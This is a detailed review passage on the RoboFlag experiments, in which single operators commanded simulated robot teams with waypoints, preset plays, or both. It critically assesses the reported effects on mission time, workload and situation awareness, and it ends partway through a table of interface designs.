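# The RoboFlag experiments on manual, automated and play-based control of robot teams

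## The RoboFlag game and the question the experiments asked

Between 2003 and 2006, a group around the psychologist Raja Parasuraman ran a series of experiments in which one person commanded a team of simulated robots in RoboFlag, a computer version of capture the flag. Some operators steered the robots by clicking on points of the field, some picked ready-made behaviors from a menu, and some could switch between the two during a game. The group wanted to know which arrangement won the most games, took the least time and put the least strain on the operator. The main account, *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005), covers a computational analysis and three experiments in which operators supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opposing robots. The results became early evidence for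 the general claim that people supervise machines better when they can choose how much to hand over.

### Why one person would command several robots

Each unmanned aircraft flying over Afghanistan in the early 2000s took four or five people to control, according to *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002). Each controller was fully occupied with low-level control, often by joystick, of the aircraft, its sensors or some other system. People hoped to use many unmanned vehicles together. Light aircraft would watch the whole Amazon or the Indian Ocean at once, small robots would scout a building for soldiers or firefighters, and a fighter pilot would fly with a few unmanned wingmen. Few of these uses would be practical if every vehicle needed its own crew. DARPA, the American defense research agency, therefore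 had a program whose goal was for one person to control five or more unmanned combat aircraft.

A person who steers one vehicle continuously with a joystick has no attention left for another, and Miller and colleagues judged that controlling several this way at once was beyond human capacity. The vehicles therefore have to do more for themselves, and there was already some evidence that this helps. *The Effects of Levels of Automation in the Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Squire, Galster and Parasuraman, 2004) cites Crandall and Goodrich, who compared driving robots remotely, giving them points to go to, and letting them follow a script, and found the script most effective.

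A script covers only what its author foresaw. In 2004 nobody could build robots that could handle whatever an opponent might try on their own, so a person had to supervise them. People who supervise automation tend to run into well-known problems. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, list over-reliance, loss of skill, a weaker grasp of the situation, and work that piles up at the worst moment. As an example of the last, they describe how an airliner's crew has to reprogram the flight management computer in the final minutes of descent if air traffic control changes the runway.

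They also describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues, published after the RoboFlag studies, that illustrates over-reliance on automation. Participants in a simulated battle had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. A decision aid recommended pairings and was right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other. Correct advice made people faster and more accurate. Wrong advice sharply reduced their accuracy, especially with the more reliable aid, whose mistakes were rare enough that people had little reason to check. A simpler aid that listed the possible pairings with distances and similar facts, but left the ranking to the person, did not cause this drop in accuracy.

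An operator with half a dozen robots can therefore either direct each one personally and run out of attention, or leave them to their routines and find out too late that a routine no longer suits the situation.

### Handing over more or less

Researchers call the range between these options supervisory control, in which the operator sets a task, the machines carry it out, and the operator watches and steps in when necessary. The term covers everything from a person who approves every move to one who glances at a screen now and then. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale for it in 1978, and engineers have talked of "levels of automation" ever since. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) uses a ten-step version. At the top step, a machine acts without anyone's approval. At the seventh, it also acts on its own but has to report what it did.

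A single scale of automation can't show when a system automates some kinds of work heavily and others hardly at all. Parasuraman and colleagues described this unevenness in 2000 and distinguished four kinds of work: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The American missile-defense system THAAD, for instance, is highly automated in the first three and leaves the last to a person.

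Christopher Miller, of the research company Smart Information Flow Technologies in Minneapolis, divided autonomy differently, according to what a boss hands over to a subordinate. His example is an assistant arranging a business trip. What Miller calls the level of abstraction is how broad a task the assistant can take on. An assistant who can act on "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" has more autonomy than one who needs to hear which website to use, whether to avoid a stopover and that the boss will want a car. The level of authority is how much the assistant can do without approval. An assistant who simply hands over the tickets has more autonomy than one who must clear each booking first. The level of aggregation is the amount of resources the assistant controls, such as a spending limit of $5,000 rather than $100.

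Of these three, abstraction and aggregation matter most for RoboFlag. "Drive to this point" and "defend the flag" differ in abstraction, while a command to one robot and a command to the whole team differ in aggregation. Furukawa's *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* describes the later experiments in these terms. Authority matters little here, and Miller concedes that the systems he had built up to then mostly held it constant.

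The designer can fix the level of automation permanently, or the level can change during use. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo distinguish two kinds of system in which it changes. In an adaptive system, the machine decides when to take over work, based on events, the operator's performance or physiological signs of overload. In an adaptable system, the operator decides. Adaptive systems are harder to predict, and people who are proud of their skill may resent the machine taking over. Adaptable systems give the operator the extra job of deciding what to delegate, possibly when there is no time for it. If that job is heavy enough, the benefit of delegating disappears.

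RoboFlag tests the adaptable kind, so this price is the thing to watch in every result that follows.

### Miller's Playbook

Miller based his model of the adaptable kind on team sports. A quarterback calls a play rather than telling each teammate where to run at every second. The others know from practice what the play is meant to achieve and how much freedom it leaves them, so the call can be very short.

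Playbook is Miller's attempt to give an operator and a set of machines common ground. It is built around a hierarchy of tasks that the operator and the planning software share. In the version for combat aircraft that Miller and colleagues describe, a ground attack consists of flying in, attacking the target and flying out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defenses, for which the software knows three methods, and flying in must begin with a takeoff. The operator can give a command at any level of the hierarchy. The top-level command "ground attack" leaves nearly every choice open, and specifying a route or an aircraft further down settles only that choice.

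In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller describes a session with a prototype for planning missions. The operator calls for an "airfield denial" mission and marks a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map. The software can work out the rest, so as few as five selections produce a workable plan for several aircraft. An operator who has more time or trusts the software less can also specify the formation or the takeoff altitude. If the operator requests something impossible, such as a target too far away for the fuel on board, the software reports that it cannot find a plan.

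Delegation requires a subordinate who knows the work and a supervisor who knows what the subordinate does badly, so that the supervisor can give closer instructions for those tasks or not delegate them at all. It saves effort only if the supervisor gives up some decisions. Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argue in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* that an operator can have this flexibility in delegating and still have a manageable workload, which is the kind of claim a timed game can test.

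Miller counts the RoboFlag interface among the prototypes of Playbook, though Squire, Galster and Parasuraman call their version restricted. It has a few plays, whereas the aircraft version has a tree of tasks and a planner that fills in what the operator leaves unspecified. It still lets the operator switch between broad and narrow commands.

### The game

Researchers at Cornell University created RoboFlag as a testbed for control engineering problems such as planning paths, dividing tasks among vehicles and acting on poor information. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) also used it. Gu (2006) describes the game in *Improving Situational Awareness in RoboFlag*, a Caltech undergraduate thesis. Two teams, red and blue, of six to ten robots each, play on a rectangular field with scattered obstacles. Each team has a home zone, a quarter-circle in one corner, and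 a circular defense zone that holds its flag. Each team tries to take the flag from the other's defense zone and carry it back to its own home zone, while preventing the other team from doing the same.

A robot may not enter its own team's defense zone, so a team cannot park robots on its flag. It also may not enter the enemy's home zone. As in the playground game, a defender can take an intruder out of the attack by tagging it. Robots can see only a limited distance, and they run out of fuel. *Enhancing RoboFlag Users' Situational Awareness*, by Shankar, Jin and colleagues, which used version 2.0 of the software, gives a range of 30 meters before a robot must return to its home zone to refuel.

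Suppose blue's six robots start in their home zone. The operator sends three to the center line to keep intruders out, leaves one near the flag, and sends the last two around the obstacles into red's half. At first that half looks empty on the screen, because no blue robot is close enough to see anything there. Then a red defender appears at the edge of one robot's vision, closes in and tags it. The other blue robot slips past while the defender is busy, reaches the flag and picks it up. To win, it still has to carry the flag home, but it took a long detour on the way out and is low on fuel. One of the three robots on the center line has gone back to refuel, and a red attacker is coming through the gap it left. The operator has been watching the robot with the flag and has perhaps two seconds to notice the attacker.

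### The version for operators

Parasuraman's group simplified the game for the experiments. It ran on two networked PCs, with a person commanding the blue team and a script controlling the red one, so that every operator met the same kinds of opponent. The script could take an offensive, a defensive or a mixed posture; in the defensive posture the red robots never went for blue's flag. A red robot appeared on the operator's screen only while it was within visual range of a blue robot. The game ended when either side carried the other's flag home. In the 2004 study that Squire, Galster and Parasuraman report, the average game lasted from about half a minute to a little over a minute and a half, depending on the red team's posture, so an operator had time only to give a handful of commands and correct some of them.

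The commands came in two sorts. Version 2.0 of RoboFlag has a whole column of buttons for automated plays, among them one that uses a decoy and one that makes a robot chase the nearest opponent. The 2004 study kept three:

- **Circle offense** sends robots to try to capture the red flag.
- **Circle defense** keeps robots around the team's own flag.
- **Patrol border** sets robots to guard the center line on the blue side.

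A robot running one of these plays continues without further orders and reacts to events such as an enemy attack, but the operator can switch it to another play at any time.

The other type of command is waypoint control, in which the operator selects one or more robots and clicks on the point of the field where they should drive. The papers call this manual control, which is a little misleading because no operator had a joystick and the robots did their own driving in every condition. When an experiment compares "manual" with "automated" control, it compares a narrow kind of delegation with a broader one. The comparison does not include the joystick work that occupied those crews of four or five over Afghanistan.

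### What the group measured, and what it expected

Two of the measures are how often the operator won and mission time, which is how long a game lasted regardless of who won. The other two are the operator's own ratings. After each game in the 2004 study, participants rated their mental workload, meaning how demanding the game had been, and their situation awareness, each from 0 to 100. The rating questions are based on two longer standard questionnaires, the NASA-TLX for workload and the 3-D SART for situation awareness.

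Situation awareness is a term from aviation. The usual definition, which Gu takes from Mica Endsley and Daniel Garland, has three parts: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and projecting what it will do next. For a RoboFlag operator, that means knowing where the red robots are, seeing that two of them are heading for the blue flag, and judging whether a blue robot can get there first. Self-ratings measure situation awareness only roughly, because they record how well operators felt they understood the game. An operator who never saw the second attacker may still have given a high rating.

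Squire, Galster and Parasuraman expected that operators whose interface offered both waypoints and plays would hand a robot to a play when the work became too much, and take it back and steer it themselves when the play was doing something useless. They also expected these operators to cope better than operators with only one kind of command against an opponent whose posture they could not know beforehand. But an operator with both kinds of command has to think about which to use as well as about the game, and in a game that may last 30 seconds this could easily outweigh the benefits. Both effects could well be real, in which case which one is larger depends on how bad the plays are, how hard the opponent is to read and how many robots there are to look after.

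The group varied these things over several experiments. The three experiments in the main journal paper appear to be the ones the group first presented at conferences in 2003 and 2004, and the computational analysis appears to be the workload model that Furukawa published separately. The samples were small. Nine people each played 45 games in the 2004 comparison of manual, automated and combined control, and 12 people took part in the study of unequal teams.

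| Year | Interfaces compared | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Combined control only (waypoints and plays together) | Offensive, defensive or mixed script; the visual range of the robots also varied |
| 2004 (March) | Waypoint control, plays only, combined control | Offensive, defensive or mixed script |
| 2004 (September) | Eight interfaces, from one fixed kind of command to a free choice of command and number of robots | Red team as large as the operator's, with four or eight robots |
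| 2005–2006 | A flexible and a restricted interface | Red team larger or smaller than the operator's |

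## The 2003 experiment: three opponent postures and three visual ranges

When Parasuraman's group began its experiments, few studies had measured how well one person could control a team of robots. Squire, Galster and Parasuraman name four in their 2004 paper, all from 2003. The four include the group's own first RoboFlag experiment and a study by Veverka and Campbell that used the same game.

Veverka and Campbell came to the problem from control engineering. Mark Campbell's group at Cornell worked on vehicles that cooperate partly on their own and partly under an operator's direction. *Experimental Demonstrations of Semi-Autonomous Control*, by Campbell, D'Andrea and colleagues, describes two testbeds for this work, RoboFlag and a long-endurance unmanned aircraft called the SeaScan. Veverka and Campbell had people play a series of RoboFlag games, varied how much control they had over the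 robots, and assessed their workload and information load, which is roughly how much an operator has to take in. Also in 2003, Zigoris and colleagues studied the balance between automated behavior and human control in RoboFlag.

In *Human Control of Multiple Robots in the RoboFlag Simulation Environment*, Parasuraman, Galster and Miller (2003) gave every operator combined control, with both waypoints and plays, in every game. Operators chose the degree of control themselves. The experimenters varied what the red team was trying to do and how far the robots could see.

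### The design

Eighteen people took part, each commanding six robots. The red team followed an offensive, defensive or mixed script, and the robots had one of three visual ranges, which made nine conditions. Each operator played five games per condition, or 45 games, and the experiment had 810 games in all.

Every operator played in all nine conditions, so the experimenters could compare each person's results across conditions. A skilled player raises the win rate in every condition and so doesn't distort the comparison between, say, a short and a long visual range. However, one person's games resemble each other, so 810 games from 18 people provide less information than 810 games from 810 people.

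The experimenters varied opponent posture and visual range, which create different kinds of uncertainty. Posture creates uncertainty about what the enemy intends. An operator can reduce it by watching the red robots during the game, and by the end will usually have a fair idea of whether they are attacking. Visual range limits how much of the field the operator can watch, and learning the enemy's intentions does not extend it.

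Visual range should matter for simple geometric reasons. If a red and a blue robot drive straight at each other at constant speed, doubling the range doubles the time between the red robot's appearance on the screen and the moment they meet. Shankar and colleagues describe each robot's field of view as a vision cone, and doubling the range of a cone with a fixed angle quadruples its area.

A short range also makes the opponent's posture harder to judge. Suppose ten seconds have passed and the operator's half of the field looks empty. With a long range, this suggests that the red team is staying in its own half and that it is safe to send more robots forward, but with a short range, three red attackers could be approaching through a part of the field that no blue robot can see.

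A short visual range could favor either kind of command. It leaves the operator less time to respond to an intruder, which is a reason to put robots on a play that responds by itself. But it also makes it more valuable to place a robot by hand where it can see an approach that the patrol does not cover. An interface with both kinds of command lets the operator use either, or use one for some robots and the other for the rest, but the operator then has to decide which to use.

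### Success and game length

The red team's posture clearly affected how long games lasted. Squire, Galster and Parasuraman reused the 2003 apparatus and procedure in 2004, but kept the visual range constant, and report that their game times agreed with the earlier result. Their games averaged a little over half a minute against an offensive red team, 39 seconds against a mixed team and 103 seconds against a defensive team.

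The order makes sense because the game can end quickly when red attacks. Red may get home with blue's flag, or blue may get home with red's flag while red's robots are away from their own half. When red only defends, the game cannot end until blue gets past the defenders and back.

Mission time is an awkward measure of how well an operator played because it includes lost games. An operator who loses the flag in 20 seconds has a shorter mission time than one who wins in 40, so a shorter time indicates better play only if the win rate doesn't fall.

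A red team on the defensive script can't win, and in 2004 the operators won every game against it. If the 2003 script behaved the same way, a third of the 810 games were of no use for comparing win rates. Any effect on the win rate would have to come from the other 540, in which red attacked with some or all of its robots.

Those games are divided among three visual ranges, leaving 90 for each combination of posture and range. Operators in 2004 won a bit under four in five games against the offensive and mixed teams. At that level, the win rate over 90 games has a standard error of about four percentage points, even ignoring that the games come from only 18 people. A difference of five points between two visual ranges would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance, while a difference of 15 or 20 points should be detectable.

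### Situation awareness

The group also collected ratings of workload and situation awareness. Shankar and colleagues report that the situation awareness ratings did not differ significantly overall between conditions. This is a little surprising, since one would expect operators to feel less well informed when their robots had a shorter visual range.

The three ranges may have differed too little to matter, or the operators may have judged their awareness only by the robots they could see, which is a weakness of self-ratings. Stopping the game and asking operators where the red robots were would have tested their awareness better.

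The questionnaire can detect differences. Shankar and colleagues based theirs on the one from the 2003 experiment and used it to compare the standard RoboFlag 2.0 screen with two redesigns. The first grouped the play buttons into offense, defense and general commands, and hid the game settings. The second also colored each robot by its remaining fuel and changed its shape according to the type of play it was running. Twenty-four people rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how much attention the game demanded, how much attention they had available, how well they understood the situation, and their overall awareness.

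The questionnaire combines the first three ratings into one score:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

For the standard screen, the average ratings give 2.67 − (5.21 − 3.25) = 0.71, compared with 6.83 for the first redesign and 7.54 for the second. The overall rating also rose, from 3.21 to 5.13 with the first redesign and 5.29 with the second. The two redesigns did not differ significantly, so the extra information about fuel and plays may have helped little beyond the tidier layout.

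These differences are large, but the comparison was not fair. All 24 people learned the game on the standard screen in a ten-minute training session and rated it straight afterwards. They tried the redesigns later, when they already knew how to play. Some of the improvement must come from practice, and Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that this order may have skewed the results. The researchers also kept no game scores, so nobody knows whether the people who felt more aware played better.

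The redesign is still relevant to the 2003 experiment, which also used version 2.0. Shankar and colleagues point out that this version listed its play buttons in no particular order and showed the robots' status below the field, away from where the operator was looking. If the 2003 operators had most or all of those buttons on screen, they had to search for the right one each time they changed plays. Such a layout makes delegation look worse than it has to be.

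### What was the interface better than?

Most readers will know this experiment as Experiment 1 in the 2005 journal article by Parasuraman and colleagues. According to the abstract, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent was unpredictably offensive or defensive. A higher success rate implies a comparison, but Squire, Galster and Parasuraman write that the 2003 study made none with static delegation, an interface that fixes how the operator gives commands. They give this gap as the reason for their own experiment, and two of the three had also worked on the 2003 one.

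The 2003 study is probably the first experiment in the journal article, since the article's second and third experiments match the group's two 2004 papers. Parasuraman, Galster and Miller are authors of both the 2003 paper and the article, and both deal with an unpredictable opponent. The article's abstract mentions neither the mixed posture nor visual range, but abstracts omit details.

The group could also have added a comparison condition before the journal article appeared, which would reconcile the two accounts. But when the group compared combined control with fixed interfaces in 2004, it found no significant difference in the share of games won. It would then be unclear why combined control clearly improved success in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2.

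If this is one study with one interface, the comparison behind "raised" has to come from within the 810 games. Comparing postures or visual ranges would show which situations were hard, but not the effect of the interface, which was the same in all of them. The other possible comparison is between games in which operators relied heavily on plays and games in which they mostly steered by hand.

This would be more relevant, but the operators chose when to use each kind of command. If they left robots on plays while things were going well and took over by hand when a red robot was about to reach the flag, games with a lot of delegation would be won more often even if the plays contributed nothing. If they instead turned to plays when they were overwhelmed, the plays would look bad however useful they were. To separate the effect of a command from the situation that prompted it, the experimenter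 has to remove one kind of command from some of the games.

The more modest account by Squire, Galster and Parasuraman is the sensible one to rely on. They take the 2003 study to have demonstrated that the Playbook interface was effective for supervising several vehicles and that RoboFlag was a workable way to collect data on such supervision. "Effective" here can mean only that people managed to run six robots with the interface, since the study did not compare it with waypoints alone or plays alone. The 2004 experiment included those alternatives, so it is the one to cite for the claim that people did better with the full interface.

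The abstract also mentions unpredictable opponents, but the nine conditions did not vary whether operators knew the red team's posture in advance. The 2003 data therefore can't show that having both kinds of command mattered more because the opponent was hard to predict.

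## The 2004 comparison of manual, automated and combined control

Squire, Galster and Parasuraman made the missing comparison in 2004 by having the same people play RoboFlag using waypoints alone, plays alone and both together. Combined control did better than one of the other two methods but at best matched the other, a weaker result than the paper's abstract claims.

### Nine operators and 405 games

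Five men and four women aged 19 to 33 were paid to take part. Each played five games in each of nine conditions (three interfaces times three scripts for the red team), which makes 405 games.

The interface changed only between blocks of games, while the red team's posture varied at random within each block, so operators always knew which commands they had but not what kind of opponent they were about to face. Before the experimenters began collecting data, each operator played one practice game in each of the nine conditions, knowing which condition it was. Each operator had therefore played against each of the red team's scripts three times and knew how it behaved.

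The rest of the training was brief. The experimenters showed the operators how to select and move robots, how to start a play, and where to read a robot's fuel and status. They also had the operators practice fetching the flag with no opponent on the field.

The three interfaces differ most when something unplanned happens. Suppose two blue robots are closing in on the red flag when a red defender moves across to block them, leaving the far side open. An operator with only waypoints can send one robot around the far side, but must also direct the other robots by hand or leave them standing. An operator with only plays can only change the robot's play and hope that the new one takes it that way. With combined control, the operator can steer one robot around the far side while the others carry on with their plays.

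In return, the operator has to remember which robots are on which play and decide within a second or two whether a particular robot is worth taking over.

### Wins and mission time

Operators won all their games against the defensive red team, 78 percent against the offensive team and 79 percent against the mixed team. The interface made no significant difference to the share of games won. Operators lost only about 58 of the 405 games, or roughly 19 per interface if the losses fell evenly, so a modest advantage for one interface could easily have gone undetected.

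Mission time depended on the interface, averaging 69.74 seconds with plays only, 54.06 seconds with waypoints only and 50.81 seconds with combined control. The opponent had a far larger effect. Games against the defensive team took over twice as long as games against either of the others.

Squire and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between averages with the differences expected from ordinary variation between people and games. The effect of interface was significant (F(2,16) = 4.88, p < .05), which shows that the averages for the three interfaces were not all the same, but not which of them differed. They found no significant interaction between interface and posture.

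The plays-only games took about 16 seconds longer than the waypoint games and about 19 seconds longer than the games with combined control. The gap between combined and waypoint control was only 3.25 seconds, less than the standard error of each average, which was four or five seconds. In their discussion, Squire and colleagues say that combined control differed from plays only but not from manual control.

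Operators who had only plays were clearly slower. The interfaces did not differ detectably in wins, so the extra seconds probably mean that these operators took longer to win.

| | Waypoints only | Plays only | Combined control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mission time | 54.06 s | 69.74 s | 50.81 s |
| Share of games won | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
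| Share of time robots were under manual control | 71.67% | none | 52.98% |
| Self-rated situation awareness (0–100) | 82.00 | 70.63 | 70.78 |
| Self-rated workload | above plays only, except against the mixed team | below waypoints only, except against the mixed team | highest |

### How operators used the choice

With combined control, the robots were under manual control 52.98 percent of the time, compared with 71.67 percent in games where operators had no plays. In those games, the robots were presumably idle without an order, refueling or out of the game after a tag for the remaining 28 percent of the time. The 52.98 percent figure therefore does not indicate an even split between steering and delegating.

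An operator who steered everything by hand would therefore have scored about 72 percent, not 100. Operators with combined control still did about three quarters as much steering as that. They mostly controlled the robots manually, with some help from plays, which largely explains why their mission times were so close to those with waypoints alone.

The red team's posture also affected how much operators steered their robots. Averaged over the two interfaces that had waypoints, robots were under manual control 67.23 percent of the time against the offensive team, 66.09 percent against the mixed team and 53.65 percent against the defensive team. A defensive opponent does not attack the operator's half, so the operator does not have to rush robots back to meet an intruder and can leave some of them where they are.

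Operators used the circle defense play most, followed by circle offense and then patrol border. This order held in all conditions but one: when operators had only plays and faced the defensive team, they relied more on circle offense.

Operators with only plays had little alternative to circle offense, since it was the only play for capturing the flag. With combined control, however, circle defense remained the most used play even against a team that never attacked. Those operators still won all their games, so they must have been capturing the flag, probably by steering the attackers by hand with waypoints while a few robots circled their own flag to guard it.

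Squire and colleagues treat the choice of plays as a sign that the Playbook interface let people adapt to an unpredictable opponent. Operators chose defensive plays when red attacked and more offensive ones when it did not. But in the study's results, the switch to offense happened with the plays-only interface. Operators with the flexible interface changed their plays less, possibly because they could adapt by steering instead. The researchers also cite the win rate, above 75 percent, as evidence that operators adapted well, but operators won about as often with the two fixed interfaces, so flexibility can't explain it.

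### Overriding plays that work badly

Squire and colleagues explain the time result by noting that plays sometimes moved the robots ineffectively, and that operators with waypoints could correct this while operators without them had to wait. The group kept this explanation in its later work. Furukawa, summarizing the next experiment, writes that less flexible interfaces suffer from "suboptimal automation or unexpected events".

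He also describes corrections, in which an operator gives all the robots one command, realizes that the strategy was poor or no longer suits the situation, and gives some of the robots something else to do. Furukawa divides the operator's work into recognizing the state of the game, deciding what to do and operating the interface. A correction requires all three, and an operator playing the offensive team has to fit them into a half-minute game.

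Operators with only plays could also make such corrections by moving a robot from one play to another, but they had no remedy when none of the three plays suited the situation. With so few plays, this must have happened often. None of them sends a single robot wide around a defender or makes it wait behind an obstacle until a patrol has passed.

The usage figures are consistent with operators taking over robots whose plays were failing, since operators used plays less when they also had waypoints. But they would also have used plays less if they had disliked them from the start. The figures are percentages of total time, so they can't show whether operators took over after plays failed or rarely started plays at all.

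Another possibility is that operators divided the work in advance, controlling attackers by hand and assigning guards to circle defense. The way they used circle defense looks more like this than like a series of rescues. The difference matters for interface design because rescuing requires the operator to keep watching the delegated robots for signs of trouble, while dividing the work requires only a rough idea of which plays are good enough to leave alone. Operators could learn this from a few practice games.

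Telling the two apart would require knowing how often a waypoint command interrupted a running play and what was happening on the field at the time. The group analyzed how much time the robots spent in each state, so it may well have had these data, but the paper reports only the totals.

Under either account, the 19-second advantage over plays alone depends on the quality of the plays. If an attacking play had found the open side of the field as quickly as a person does, operators with only plays would have caught up, and waypoints would have added little except another choice to make. With worse plays, the advantage would have been larger. The experiment measured how much it helps to have waypoints in addition to three particular plays.

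In RoboFlag, sending robots from point to point was faster than relying on plays, the reverse of what Crandall and Goodrich had found for scripted robots. Squire and colleagues cite Crandall and Goodrich to support their own conclusion about workload but don't comment on this difference.

The opponent is the most natural explanation for this, because the second team is trying to stop the plays from working. An operator who can see that the usual route is blocked has information that the play may not use.

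### Situation awareness

Operators rated their situation awareness highest when they had only waypoints, at 82.00 out of 100, compared with 70.63 for plays only and 70.78 for combined control. Squire and colleagues attribute the high rating to predictability, because a robot with a waypoint goes where the operator sent it, while a robot on a play may react to something the operator hasn't noticed.

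By this reasoning, awareness under combined control should have fallen in between. Its operators steered about three-quarters as much as those with waypoints only, so if awareness rose in proportion to steering, their rating would have been about 79. Instead it was practically the same as with no steering. Combined control did, however, recover the time lost with plays only.

The authors suggest that the extra mental work of choosing between plays and waypoints took attention away from the field. This is plausible, but at least two other explanations would also fit the results.

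The operator's awareness may depend on the least predictable robots in the team. If four robots are following the operator's commands and two are running a play, the operator still has to watch those two, and may feel almost as poorly informed as if all six were running plays. In that case, a partial return to manual control improves awareness very little, however easy it is to choose between commands.

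The rating method may also have lowered the scores. The operators' instructions drew on the 3-D SART, in which demands on attention reduce the awareness score, so operators who followed that approach would have rated their awareness lower when a busy interface made a game feel demanding. This can't be the whole explanation, because operators who had only plays gave equally low ratings without finding the games especially demanding.

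The ratings also varied with the opponent, from 78.30 against the offensive team to 73.93 against the mixed team and 71.19 against the defensive team. Squire and colleagues attributed this to difficulty because the games against the defensive team took longest. Duration is an odd measure of difficulty here, since nobody lost those games.

Visibility seems a better explanation. Attacking robots come into the operator's view on their own, but defenders stay in their own half, where no blue robot can see them until one goes there. An operator facing a defensive team may spend most of a minute watching a field that appears empty, and a modest rating would then be accurate.

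### Workload

Operators rated their mental workload highest when they had both kinds of command. They rated waypoints alone as more demanding than plays alone, except against the mixed team, where the order was reversed. The differences between the interfaces varied significantly with the red team's posture.

One possible reason for the exception is that a mixed team attacks and defends at the same time, so an operator with plays only has to split the robots between offense and defense and keep adjusting the split. But the difference there was only a trend and may be noise.

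Operators felt more burdened with combined control than when they did all the steering themselves, even though they handed about a quarter of it over to the plays. The authors had hoped for the opposite.

This result supports the paper's explanation that choosing between the two kinds of command adds to the operator's workload. If workload depended only on the amount of steering, combined control would fall between the other two interfaces. Workload was instead highest under combined control, so something other than steering must have added to it, and the choice between commands is the main thing that only combined control requires. Furukawa later built the same idea into his model of the operator by assuming that decisions take longer when there are more alternatives.

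For the same reason, the authors' conclusion that the study confirmed a trade-off between manual control and workload should be qualified. The trade-off fits the waypoints-only and plays-only conditions reasonably well, since operators who steered everything were faster and felt better informed, but also worked harder in two of the three postures. It doesn't fit combined control, where operators steered less than with waypoints only but worked harder and felt less well informed.

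Inexperience may also have raised these workload ratings. Each operator had played three practice games with combined control, one per posture, before the real games began. People who use an interface every day develop habits, such as always leaving two robots on guard, which take much less thought than decisions. It is unclear how much of the extra workload would have disappeared after a week of practice.

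*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, describes a different experiment, which gives some idea of what happens when the operator doesn't have to choose between manual and automated control. Participants identified targets that an unmanned aircraft had found, rerouted a ground vehicle around obstacles, answered messages and watched a map for changes. In one condition they did all of this themselves. In another, software identified the targets throughout. In the third, the software took over this task only if the person was noticing fewer than half of the changes on the map.

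Participants noticed more changes with the software than without it, and the most when it came on only as needed. Their answers to questions about the threat from enemy units, asked during the mission, showed a similar pattern. Workload, measured on the same kind of 0-to-100 scale as in RoboFlag, was lower with either form of the software than without it.

In the later experiment, automation reduced workload and improved awareness, and nobody had to decide when to use it. In RoboFlag, operators did have to decide, and combined control gave them a higher workload and lower awareness ratings than waypoints alone. This is what one would expect if deciding when to use automation is the demanding part. But the two experiments are far from directly comparable. The software in the later experiment took over a whole separate task, while a RoboFlag play controls robots that the operator still has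 to keep track of. The later experiment also tested awareness with questions that had right and wrong answers, while RoboFlag asked people how aware they felt.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo presume that operators who start the automation themselves will find it less unpredictable. The 2004 awareness ratings cast doubt on whether starting it themselves is enough. Operators chose every play in RoboFlag, yet they felt less well informed than when they steered the robots. An operator can know which play they started without knowing where the robots will be in five seconds.

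### The claimed benefit over both alternatives

According to the abstract of the 2004 paper, combined control had significant benefits over manual control alone or automation alone. The mission times support the claimed benefit over automation alone. Operators with combined control finished 19 seconds sooner than those with plays only, but they had a higher workload, and there was no detectable difference in wins.

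The results do not support the first half. Compared with waypoints only, combined control did not significantly improve wins, and its lead in time was too small to distinguish from chance. Its operators rated their awareness 11 points lower and their workload higher. Based on these numbers alone, a designer equipping one person to command six robots in this game could reasonably leave the plays out.

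One can still defend the weaker claim that offering both manual control and plays protects a designer against choosing the worse one. Designers often don't know in advance how good the plays will be or how well people will manage by hand. In 2004, operators with both kinds of command were about as fast as operators with the better single kind, so a designer who offered both would have avoided the mistake of offering only plays. Whether this protection is worth the extra workload depends on how likely the designer is to choose wrongly.

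The comparison appears again as Experiment 2 of the 2005 journal article by Parasuraman and colleagues. The article's abstract reports that operators performed better when they could use plays and manual control flexibly, with a small increase in workload. It does not mention the situation awareness ratings.

"Superior" is accurate if combined control is compared only with plays, but a reader who doesn't know the conference paper will naturally assume that it also beat manual control. The journal version might have further data or a different analysis that supports this reading. If it uses the same nine operators and the same game times, combined control's advantage over manual control is three seconds, which the group's earlier paper did not count as a difference.

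Two years later, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo were more careful, citing the journal article as "some preliminary evidence" that letting operators delegate can help. They wrote that much more work was needed to find out whether the benefit holds under high workload and stress. The operators in 2004 had no tasks besides the game and were in no danger, yet they already found combined control the most demanding of the three interfaces.

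## Eight interfaces with four or eight robots, and a computer model of the workload

In the March 2004 study, operators with combined control could choose both the kind of command and how many robots should receive it. The group's next experiment separated these two choices. Peter Squire, Hiroshi Furukawa, Scott Galster, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman presented it in New Orleans in September 2004, in a paper whose title begins "Adaptability and flexibility are key!" The experiment appears to be Experiment 3 in the 2005 journal article by Parasuraman and colleagues.

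Operators in the earlier experiments had commanded six robots, while these operators commanded either four or eight, against a red team of the same size. DARPA wanted one person to control at least five aircraft, so four robots is just below that goal and eight is well above it.

### Level of command and number of robots

The design uses abstraction and aggregation, two of the dimensions of delegation that Miller had distinguished. Furukawa describes three levels of abstraction. At the lowest, the operator sets a waypoint. At the next, the operator starts one of the three plays from the March study. The highest is the superplay, a single command that gives several robots a mix of plays. Each of the three superplays (offense, defense and mixed) needed more than one robot.

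Aggregation is the number of robots that receive a command. Some interfaces sent each command to one robot, some to the whole team, and some to any number the operator chose. One interface also let the operator choose the level of abstraction.

The last two columns of the table below show how many commands each interface requires to send half the team to attack and keep the other half back as guards. These counts come from the interfaces' definitions, not from the experiment.

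| Interface | Kind of command | Robots per command | Type | Commands, four robots | Commands, eight robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual-Waypoint | Waypoint | One | Restricted | 4 | 8 |
| Individual-Play | Play | One | Restricted | 4 | 8 |
| All-Waypoint | Waypoint | All | Restricted | Impossible | Impossible |
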